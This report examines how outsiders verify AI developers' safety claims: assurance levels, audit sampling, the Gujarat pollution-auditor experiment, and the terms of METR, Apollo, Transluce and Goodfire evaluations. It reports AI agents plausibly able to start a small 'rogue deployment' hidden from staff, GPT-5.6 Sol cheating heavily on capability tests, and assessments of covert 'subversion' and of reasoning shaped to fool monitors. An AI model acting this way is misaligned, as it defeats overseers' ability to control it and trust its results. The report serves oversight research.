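Brundage and colleagues call the levels "preliminary sketches", and their list of what each level can catch is based on judgement rather than measured error rates. The levels also combine depth of access with the length and breadth of the audit. A verifier with complete access logs could establish in two weeks whether one model's tests finished on time and still know almost nothing about the rest of the company. The published finding should therefore describe the evidence behind each claim as well as give a level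 for the whole audit.

### Following a framework and having a good one

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review judges whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. Homewood and colleagues deal only with compliance.

A developer can pass a review of whether it followed its safety framework and fail a review of whether that framework is adequate, or the reverse. It might give every new model a multiple-choice quiz about hacking, as its framework requires, and still miss one that can break into real networks. Another developer might have excellent tests but break its framework by letting 20 extra people use a model an hour too early.

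The two reviews also need different skills. A careful accountant could check whether the quiz took place before access opened, but only someone who understands hacking could see that the quiz is useless. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to examine the tests themselves. In a methodology review, experts might ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. In a holistic review, they follow the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Outsiders can also attack the model with their own methods instead of the developer's.

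Companies write their own safety frameworks, so a company can most easily pass a compliance review by promising very little. If it then announces that an independent review found it "compliant", many readers will assume it is safe. They might even rank it above a competitor that failed one part of a much stricter framework. A published result should therefore include the kind of review and the exact wording of the commitments that the reviewers checked.

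Homewood and colleagues set out the main choices in designing a compliance review, beginning with who conducts it. They rate the four largest accounting firms highly for compliance experience, reputation and handling secrets, but low for knowledge of AI. Specialist evaluation firms such as METR know a great deal about AI but have never done compliance reviews. An accounting firm and an evaluation firm working together could provide both kinds of expertise. Law firms are another option, partly because attorney-client privilege may keep the findings confidential, which protects the company but could also let it hide a bad result from everyone else.

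Reviewers also have to turn the framework into something they can test. They can grade its sentences directly, which takes little effort but leaves vague promises open to interpretation. Or they can break each promise into controls, meaning specific procedures or technical measures, and test a random selection. One control for the testing rule might be that the access system blocks the 101st account until the head of testing signs. Reviewers should check that the block worked whenever a model reached the limit, since a control can exist but be switched off. Homewood and colleagues would let the company write the list of controls, so somebody independent should approve it. They also discuss grading the maturity of each process on a five-level scale, but think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

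Reviews can take place whenever the company chooses, at fixed intervals, or in response to events such as a planned release. A company that chooses the timing can wait until everything looks good. Fixed dates prevent this, although staff may behave better as the date approaches. If the review comes before each major release, that temporary improvement happens when it is most useful, but the company also has a reason to resist any finding that would delay the launch.

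Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. In the minimalist package, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and grades the framework as written. The company announces that a review took place, but delays nothing if the result is bad and sets no date for the next review. Outsiders would learn almost nothing about whether staff wait for test results. The "more ambitious" package adds an evaluation firm, internal procedures, staff interviews and a short list of controls. The company publishes the overall result, repeats the review every year and delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. The comprehensive package adds technical evidence and a public summary report. Of the first two packages, either of which Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage in their first review, only the "more ambitious"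 one would really test practice.

### How many cases to check

A verifier can easily check all seven models in the earlier example, but other claims cover far more cases. For example, a developer might say that it made 2,000 changes to its models' safety filters last year and that a second engineer reviewed each one.

If the developer actually skipped the review in 5% of cases, a randomly chosen change has a 95% chance of looking clean. The chance that two random changes both look clean is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For *n* changes it is 0.95 to the power *n*, and the verifier wants this to fall below 5%:

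- 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051
- 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

If a developer breaks a rule in 5% of cases, a verifier who checks 59 random cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. If the developer breaks it in only 1% of cases, there is about a 55% chance that all 59 will look clean, and the verifier would need to check 299 to have the same 95% chance. Finding no breach in 59 cases therefore does not mean there is a 95% chance that the developer always follows the rule. The verifier needs somewhat fewer cases when the total is small. For example, 45 random cases would be enough if there were only 100 changes and five of them were breaches.

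The calculation doesn't work if the developer chooses the cases. If 2,000 changes include 100 breaches, the developer could fill the whole sample from the 1,900 clean ones. Random selection from the developer's own list has a similar weakness, because the list may leave out the worst cases. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-controlled flagship product and misses a riskier internal model or a version built for one customer. The verifier should try to rebuild the list from records the developer keeps for other reasons, such as those from the software that deploys changes.

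Sampling also fails when a single breach is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose the developer properly reviewed 1,999 of 2,000 changes, and the remaining one let users get help with a biological weapon. A random sample of 59 changes has about a 3% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the verifier would have to check 1,900.

Software can often check every change. A short program could compare the time of each change with the time of its review, and the verifier could save its interviews for cases that need judgement. The verifier should also pick some cases because they look risky, such as changes made the night before a launch. These are more likely to reveal a breach, but the verifier has to keep them separate from the random sample when estimating how common breaches are.

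### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All of this assumes that the verifier wants to find the truth, but the company being checked usually chooses the verifier, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. While there is no comparable experiment with AI auditors, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a very good one from industrial pollution in India.

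Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

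The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random, and left the other 240 under the old system. Under the new system, they randomly assigned an auditor to each factory. A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

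Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% of the sample exceeded it. The auditors had reported readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, at 73% of the factories, while the colleges found readings in that range at only 19%. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

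The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting more honest auditors. Some cheating continued in the new system, where auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% when the colleges took the measurements.

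The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to lose from an honest report.

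The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

In Gujarat, certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not produce honest reports while the factories chose and paid their auditors. AI companies would have the same power over their auditors, so these safeguards may fail for AI audits too. But the experiment does not justify predicting the same 80% improvement. Another team can check a factory audit by measuring emissions again ten days later, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a safety test was thorough. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and random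 assignment would achieve little if only three firms were qualified to audit AI companies.

### Keeping the verifier honest

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the audit's result, but they recognise that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

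Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, which would be difficult in such a small market. If all nine developers in the AI Safety Index paid one auditor equal fees, each would provide 11% of its income. The auditor would need at least eleven clients paying equal fees to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work. That work should not include consulting for the companies they audit.

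A central fund like the one in Gujarat would solve more of the problem. Developers could pay into it, and an outside body could assign the auditors. That body would have to set the terms of access as well as the fee, because otherwise a developer might reward friendly auditors with quicker answers and better access. Individual auditors can also have conflicts of interest, since many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under audit and make other team members disclose theirs. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, although a long one could exclude much of the small pool of experts.

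Even an honest auditor's public report can mislead if the company controls what gets published. Companies have good reasons to redact some details, such as an unfixed weakness, but Homewood and colleagues note that readers may suspect them of hiding bad findings. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish a summary if the auditor attests that it is fair, with an arbitrator settling disputes over redactions. Having the auditor write the summary would be safer, and Homewood and colleagues report that this is common in finance. At a minimum, the company should not be able to remove the assurance level, the list of evidence it refused to provide or the number of breaches. A company can disclose that one of seven models broke the rule, for example, without revealing how the model works.

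The verifier's accuracy also needs testing. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It could give a second auditor the same access as the first and have it repeat the work. Agreement between their conclusions would be a measure of reliability.

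The number of re-checks strongly affects the chance of catching a dishonest auditor. If an overseer repeats a random 20% of findings, as in Gujarat, it has about an 89% chance of repeating at least one falsified finding when the auditor has falsified ten, but only a 36% chance when the auditor has falsified two. Since AI companies may commission just one or two audits a year, the overseer should re-check some claims within every audit instead of repeating a few whole audits.

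Two auditors can also agree because they missed the same thing. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. With the consent of a few executives, an overseer could plant a false access record at an AI company and see whether the verifier finds it. Repeating this would measure how often verifiers miss a breach known to be there. If they missed three in ten, finding no breaches in a sample of 59 cases would give about 88% confidence, instead of 95%, that a rule is broken less than 5% of the time.

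## Outside checks of developers' reports so far

METR has done much of the outside checking at frontier developers. It lists fifteen evaluation reports since March 2023 and worked with the developer on twelve of them. The other three cover Chinese models that anyone could download. METR accepts no payment for this work, so it has no fee like the one that gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to please the factories. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free usage, and it still needs the companies to grant it access for future evaluations.

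In these exercises METR used both its own results and information the company provided. It matters which of these a conclusion depends on, because an evaluator doesn't verify a company's answer just by reading it.

### GPT-5 and gpt-oss

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it combined its own tests with an assurance checklist, on which OpenAI self-reported answers to questions that tests of the model could not settle. Outside testing of GPT-5 mostly assessed what the model could do. OpenAI lists assessments of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks. A score on a hacking test can't show whether a company accurately reported how it trained the model.

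OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report before publication, and METR (2025) writes that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It says the same about its October 2025 review of OpenAI's safety experiments on the open-weight model gpt-oss. In the gpt-oss review, METR had recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for its risk thresholds, and it described OpenAI's response partly by comparing the published paper with an earlier draft. METR removed the comparison at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential. OpenAI published its own list of the recommendations it had applied and why, but readers lost one independent way to judge its response.

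### One exercise, four companies

In late 2025 METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. It tried this between 16 February and 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

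For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR collected key claims through a questionnaire and then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report, which came out in May. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the public report.

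A summary of the evidence in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes it possible to separate much of what METR tested from what it received.

| Question | METR's own evidence | What the companies supplied |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Benchmarks, including four of its own, and eight open-ended tasks | Accounts of how staff used agents |
| Did they misbehave? | Cheating in METR's own tests | Private reports of incidents |
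| Would monitoring catch them? | Experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning can be, and direct tests of Anthropic's monitoring | Descriptions of monitoring systems, and statements about how they trained their models |

One of those statements was that the companies had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR relied on it because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less useful if the company has trained that reasoning to look good. METR's experiments help to judge how far to trust the reasoning, but they can't establish what a company did during training. Establishing that would take training records and interviews with the engineers. The word "intentionally" makes the statement even harder to disprove, because it would still be true if a company had trained the reasoning to look legible by accident.

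METR had much better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring software. One of its researchers spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing whether the software would catch severe misbehaviour. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. An Anthropic employee had started the project separately from the pilot. It is a good example of checking a practice, because even an accurate description of the software could have left out weaknesses that nobody at Anthropic knew about. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

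The pilot's public report begins with a redaction statement, in which METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. This is more informative than leaving gaps unexplained, but METR decided what counted as important. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

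Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. If six companies had started and two had left after seeing unflattering private reports, the public report would still have described four participants. Readers therefore can't assume that METR examined only the four listed companies, or that an unlisted company refused to take part.

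METR says openly that it accepted these terms because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusion. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a regulator or customer cannot use the report to learn which of the four has the best safety practice.

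The pilot still allowed METR to conclude that agents inside the companies plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. A test of a single released model could not have produced this conclusion, which covers a period when the public could not see most of the models involved. The pilot provided less evidence about which safety practices the companies followed, and for much of that METR relied only on the companies' own statements.

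### Updated answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

The questionnaire was used again in June, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims and gave METR access to two versions of the model and to the model's raw reasoning. METR says its testing focused on capabilities, so the evaluation did not test OpenAI's answers.

Even the capability testing was inconclusive. METR usually estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left out the affected attempts (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR doesn't consider any of these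 figures robust.

METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Its own test had failed to settle the matter, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended partly on numbers from the company under evaluation.

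METR also saw tentative evidence that OpenAI's monitoring worked and that the company was willing to report what it found, because OpenAI had shared internal incidents in which the model misbehaved. These incidents show that the monitoring caught some problems, but to estimate how many it missed, an evaluator would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't provide that access.

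OpenAI had more control over publication than in the pilot a few months earlier. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The terms had loosened for one project and tightened for the next, so later evaluations are not necessarily more independent.

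### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues how much risk its models pose. METR published five reviews of these reports or sections of them between October 2025 and November 2026. Reviewing a report starts from the company's own argument, so it is closer to verifying a self-report than testing a model is.

Anthropic argued in one section of its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. It gave METR additional non-public material to help it judge this claim. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated the review and made both versions available, each with an appendix on the process and the differences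 between them (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see what changed, unlike when OpenAI asked METR to leave out the comparison with a draft.

The risk may still have been low despite METR's finding, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. The case also shows that an evaluator can criticise a company in public and keep its access, at least at Anthropic. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

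That last point is close to what a compliance review would examine, namely whether a model had reached a threshold the company set for itself. Otherwise, METR mostly reviews adequacy, meaning whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion about risk. A favourable review therefore shouldn't reassure a director that staff followed the rules.

The August review was part of a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR interviewed staff, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, and found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Although research speed is not itself a safety practice, the assessment is the clearest example so far of an evaluator with broad access but little freedom to publish what it saw.

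Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, and METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. According to the report, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because an outside expert who saw the same data might have read it differently. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would show competitors how to go faster and so make the risks worse.

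McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a training method but much weaker for most facts about safety practice, such as how many models' tests finished on time.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had set out the opposite ideal in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists elsewhere can form their own views and tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. She also thinks much of the talk about verification is premature, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks outsiders should investigate the main questions themselves.

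She is probably right about claims such as "the risk is very low", which nobody could disprove by checking logs. But a developer can make a precise claim about what its staff did even when nobody agrees on how dangerous its models are. Checking the hypothetical claim that the developer finished the tests before 100 employees had access would require only a definition of the tests and two sets of dates. Investigation is still necessary for anything the company has chosen not to make claims about.

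### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Such verification is much closer to a compliance audit than to an ordinary model evaluation.

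According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish when negotiating terms, though Anthropic became more open as talks went on. METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

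The next day Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them in public without revealing the redacted content.

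With this access, METR could in principle check details such as whether staff had waited for test results, if it can see the relevant logs. The ban on legally privileged information could limit these checks. If a company's lawyers oversee an internal inquiry into a skipped test, they may be able to claim privilege over its findings, and METR would have to reconstruct the events from other records.

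Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the highest, and most of the others get less access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Organisations called "independent evaluators" therefore have very different rights, and readers need to know an evaluator's tier to judge how far to trust a favourable report.

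Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture raises the more familiar problem of financial ties. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Losing one client might hardly matter to a firm as large as Accenture, but the people who run the joint business would have a reason to want a lenient report. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting.

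### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one principle would give OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, whose terms differ considerably: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

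Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
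- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Developers rarely submit a list of claims like this to an outsider. The claim about internal use is the closest to being checkable, because a single recorded attempt could disprove it. It would be easier to check if it included a start date, a list of models and a definition of an attempt.

Apollo's use of interviews is much more restricted. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team used a model for a week before its tests were finished. If Apollo can find no record of this, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but may not report what the engineer said. If OpenAI agrees, the published evidence is a statement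 from the company. Either way, the interview loses its main advantage of providing information from someone other than management.

The engineer may also never speak to Apollo. OpenAI decides in advance which employees the assessors may talk to, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wants to report a problem privately would have good reason not to approach Apollo. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

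Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published unusually detailed terms for its review of OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to assess how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff who take part. Transluce will see a handful of models, selected internal tests and many records of past test runs, which it says is not equivalent to an employee's access. It will report what further access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, which would help readers distinguish practices it found satisfactory from those it never saw.

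Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. It will report its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that OpenAI had tested an internal model poorly, it could tell the committee but not the public. This is a serious limit because outsiders already know least about internal use.

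METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample its records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders would be unwise to count it as an audit.

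Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, agrees, noting that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which an employee could read. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. OpenAI says that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The critics are right that the programme falls short of the pledge, since Transluce itself says it does not have employee-like access. The programme could still produce better evidence than OpenAI had previously allowed, particularly if the assessors report every request that OpenAI refuses.

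### Audits by promise and by law

All of these arrangements are voluntary, as is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026. Anthropic says the signers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes its programme as supporting its commitments under the accord. An "auditor or evaluator" could be a team with months of access to internal records or one with a few weeks of access to selected tests, so a company's claim to have kept this pledge is not very informative by itself.

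Some lawmakers want to make outside checks compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Rubio-Licht reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress that OpenAI supports, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Two California bills deal with those who do the checking. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI models.

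A legal duty to undergo audits would prevent a company from withdrawing silently when it disliked the results. It would not by itself make the audits honest, as the legally required audits in Gujarat showed. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, an annual requirement might mainly increase demand for lenient auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, including a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

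### Placing the cases on the assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for audits of a whole company, but most of these exercises covered a single model, system or argument, so the table gives a level only for what each exercise covered. All the placements are the author's own. For work that had just begun or not yet started by late November 2026, the placements show the level that the announced terms might allow. At AAL-3, auditors can examine any system or decision. Even METR's team at Anthropic would fall short of that level, because Anthropic withholds some information from it.

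| Case | Author's placement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | AAL-1 at most | Tests of one model, with a checklist that OpenAI filled in |
| Frontier Risk Report pilot, February to March 2026 | AAL-1 | Access to internal models, but mostly company accounts of practice |
| Tests of monitoring inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | AAL-2, for monitoring only | Three weeks of direct testing at each company |
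| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | AAL-1 | Inconclusive capability tests and updated answers from OpenAI |
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | AAL-1 | Non-public documents, used to judge one argument |
| Review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and assessment of its research speed | AAL-2, for automated research only | Extensive internal data and staff interviews |
| SecureBio's review at Anthropic | AAL-1 | Narrow question and limited access |
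| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Possibly AAL-2 | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Apollo Research and METR at OpenAI | Possibly AAL-2, within the agreed scope | Training and monitoring records, but OpenAI sets the limits on access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Possibly AAL-1 | Six weeks with selected models and tests |
| Accenture at Anthropic and Goodfire at OpenAI | None | Too little public detail about what they will verify |
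| White House accord | None | A promise of outside checks, which could be at any level |

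## Surveys of staff inside the developers

Unlike OpenAI's outside assessors, survey researchers don't need a company's permission to approach its staff. They can ask hundreds of people the same questions, but each answer will be much shallower than one from an auditor's interview.

### Events, climate and attitudes

Survey questions for staff can be about events or about safety climate. "In the last six months, did you see anyone shorten a safety test?" is about an event, so it has a true answer, which a verifier with the test records might be able to confirm. An example of a safety climate question is "When a launch date and a safety test conflict, which usually wins here?" Zohar's influential 1980 definition, quoted by Griffin and Curcuruto, describes safety climate as workers' "molar and unified set of cognitions" about safety in their organisation. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus,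 Payne and colleagues, 2010) defines it more plainly as employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices.

By that definition, "Safety matters to me" doesn't belong in a climate questionnaire, because it describes the respondent rather than the organisation. Evidence from nuclear power also suggests leaving it out. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed workers at American nuclear plants for *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7. Workers at plants with poor records agreed almost as strongly as everyone else, so the answers had little connection with most measures of plant safety.

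Beus and colleagues also exclude questions about how dangerous the work is, since firefighting is risky even in a very careful fire service. Asking an AI company's staff how worried they are about AI would be the equivalent mistake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He could believe that whether or not Anthropic finishes its tests on time, so his estimate doesn't measure the company's safety practice.

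Event questions give better evidence about specific practices, but the answers may not show how many separate events occurred. Ten people who report a shortened test may have seen ten different tests or the same one. Researchers could ask which test it was and in which month, but those details might reveal who answered. Climate questions are less likely to identify respondents, and they can pick up pressure that never leads to a recorded breach, such as a manager's visible impatience whenever somebody mentions testing.

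### Who could know

Most employees can't see most safety practices. Job titles and access rules differ between companies, so this table is only a rough guide.

| Practice | Who could have seen it | Who would mostly be guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody shortened a safety test | Testers and the engineers who run the tests | Sales staff and most product engineers |
| Staff used a model before its tests ended | Early users for the access date, testers for the end date | Anyone who knows only one of the dates |
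| An executive approved an exception | Senior managers and the release team | Most researchers |
| The company investigated a reported concern | The person who reported it, and legal or personnel staff | Nearly everyone else |
| Managers put deadlines ahead of safety | Almost anyone, about their own team | Almost anyone, about other teams |

Morrow and colleagues let respondents choose "do not know/no opportunity to observe" for every statement. An AI survey needs the same option, because otherwise a salesperson who has never heard of a shortened test may answer "no". Researchers should then report how many respondents could have seen the event. Twelve reports of shortened tests would be far more worrying from 40 testers than from 1,000 employees of all kinds.

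Seniority also affects the answers. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* found that managers almost always viewed safety culture more positively than the people doing the work. A company could therefore improve its average score just by getting more managers to respond. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote in September that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He meant concern about the technology, so both observations could be true. A survey that recorded seniority in broad bands could test them separately.

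### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, is a non-profit that works to protect employees in AI who raise concerns. It developed its 2026 survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core survey takes about five minutes and an optional extension takes another ten. Respondents can also book a separate interview.

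AIWI asks staff whether they are aware of concerns they could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels exist for disclosing them. The Future of Life Institute asks the companies about whistleblowing, so the staff's answers to AIWI could show whether policies that seem good as written work for the people they are meant to protect. Judging by its topics, the survey would reveal much less about other practices, such as whether testing finishes before staff get access to a model.

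Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This probably makes nervous employees more willing to start, but if many leave out their employer, AIWI will learn about the industry in general and little about any one developer. AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, and tells staff that flattering or criticising their employer therefore achieves nothing. This is a sensible way to reduce bias, though it makes the survey less useful to anyone choosing between developers.

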